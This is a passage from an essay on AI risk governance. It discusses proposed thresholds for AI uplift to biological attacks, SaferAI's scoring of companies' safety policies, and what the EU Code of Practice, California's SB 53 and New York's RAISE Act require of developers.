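The same method does not produce a threshold for biological attacks. Anterola and colleagues divide an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and measure harm in casualties. But they do not estimate the number of attempts or the harm per success, and they have no past attacks against which to check the chance of completing all six stages.

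The available tests cover the stages unevenly. On questions about planning, models score as high as the tests can measure. On a test of practical problem-solving in virology, a leading model scored about 52% and experts about 22%. There is much less evidence about the stages that depend on materials, equipment and hands-on skill, and none of the tests that Anterola and colleagues considered is specific to delivery. No existing test combines coverage of the whole chain, the ability to distinguish between the best models, and validation by more than one organisation.

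They therefore describe what a threshold might look like once specialists have estimated how AI affects each stage. Simulations would combine those estimates, and a model would cross the threshold if the 90th percentile of the results showed at least a doubling in the chance of a completed attack. A developer would then have to act even if there were only about a one-in-ten chance that its model had this effect. Such caution would be reasonable given how severe the harm could be.

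They also want to count only improvements at the practical stages, because they say better planning leaves the overall chance of success unchanged. But their formula multiplies the chances of success at each stage, so raising the chance of adequate planning from 20% to 80% makes the whole attack four times as likely to succeed, however difficult the other stages are. The overall chance may still be tiny, but the increase should count towards a threshold based on a ratio. The restriction makes sense only if attackers could already plan well without AI, which specialists would have to judge.

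Even without a figure, the analysis is useful because it identifies the missing measurements. It also shows that agreement among companies can be superficial. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all describe a lower biological threshold involving actors with modest skills or resources, but Anthropic has conceded that it is hard to determine confidently whether a model passes its version.

### How the policies scored

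Vague wording is common across the industry. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve published policies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could make up much of the shortfall without solving open research problems.

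Risk modelling falls under risk identification, where the median score was 16% and a policy combining every company's best practices would have scored 47%. For risk analysis and evaluation, which includes setting a tolerance, the figures were 17% and 39%. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance. Stelling and colleagues found that companies relied on words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. If a company doesn't state its tolerance, its choice of safeguards is the only evidence of how much risk it accepts.

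Stelling and her colleagues did this work at SaferAI and based their scoring criteria on a risk management framework that SaferAI researchers helped develop, so a company that manages risk well in another way could score poorly. They also scored policies that some companies, including Anthropic, have since replaced. But the finding about tolerance does not depend much on the scoring method, because anyone can read the policies and confirm that they contain no probabilities. Stelling and her colleagues conclude that the policies are more useful for improving a company's own risk management than for helping outsiders hold it to account.

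### What European and American law require

The European Union has the most detailed rules on both scenarios and risk acceptance. Its AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks, and these companies can show that they comply by signing the Act's Code of Practice, published in July 2025.

A company that signs the Code must write scenarios for each systemic risk it identifies. These risks must always include weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The company then uses the scenarios to model the risk and estimates the probability and severity of the harm. The Code allows the estimate to be a number, a risk matrix or a word such as "moderate".

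To decide whether a risk is acceptable, the company must define measurable tiers based on what its models can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It must justify the tiers, allow a safety margin, and proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable. The company must therefore set and defend a limit, but it chooses the level. The EU's AI Office, unlike the public, receives the company's framework and can question the reasoning. Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025, so it has to show compliance with the Act in some other way.

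The Code also covers who makes these decisions. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that companies must assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. If different people hold them, a manager who wants to release a model is less likely to be the only one deciding whether its risk is acceptable.

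California's SB 53 requires less. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, but they do not have to write scenarios or keep the risk below any particular level. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear.

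This gives developers a reason to keep their promises vague. A court could recognise when a company had broken a promise to cause no more than 100 extra invoice frauds a year, but a company that promised to avoid "severe" harm would be much harder to fine. A legislature could remove this incentive by requiring every developer to state a probability and a severity, even if it let developers choose the figures.

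New York came closer to a rule on acceptable risk in the first version of its RAISE Act, which barred large developers from deploying a model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The version that takes effect in January 2027 follows California's approach more closely.

Anthropic argues that third parties should eventually decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether each case is good enough. Anterola and colleagues want an oversight body that can audit and penalise companies, and suggest building it on the EU Code or a successor to California's law. Such a body could run the cyber test on its own computers, but it could judge whether a restricted release was safe only with the companies' internal records of how often their safeguards fail.
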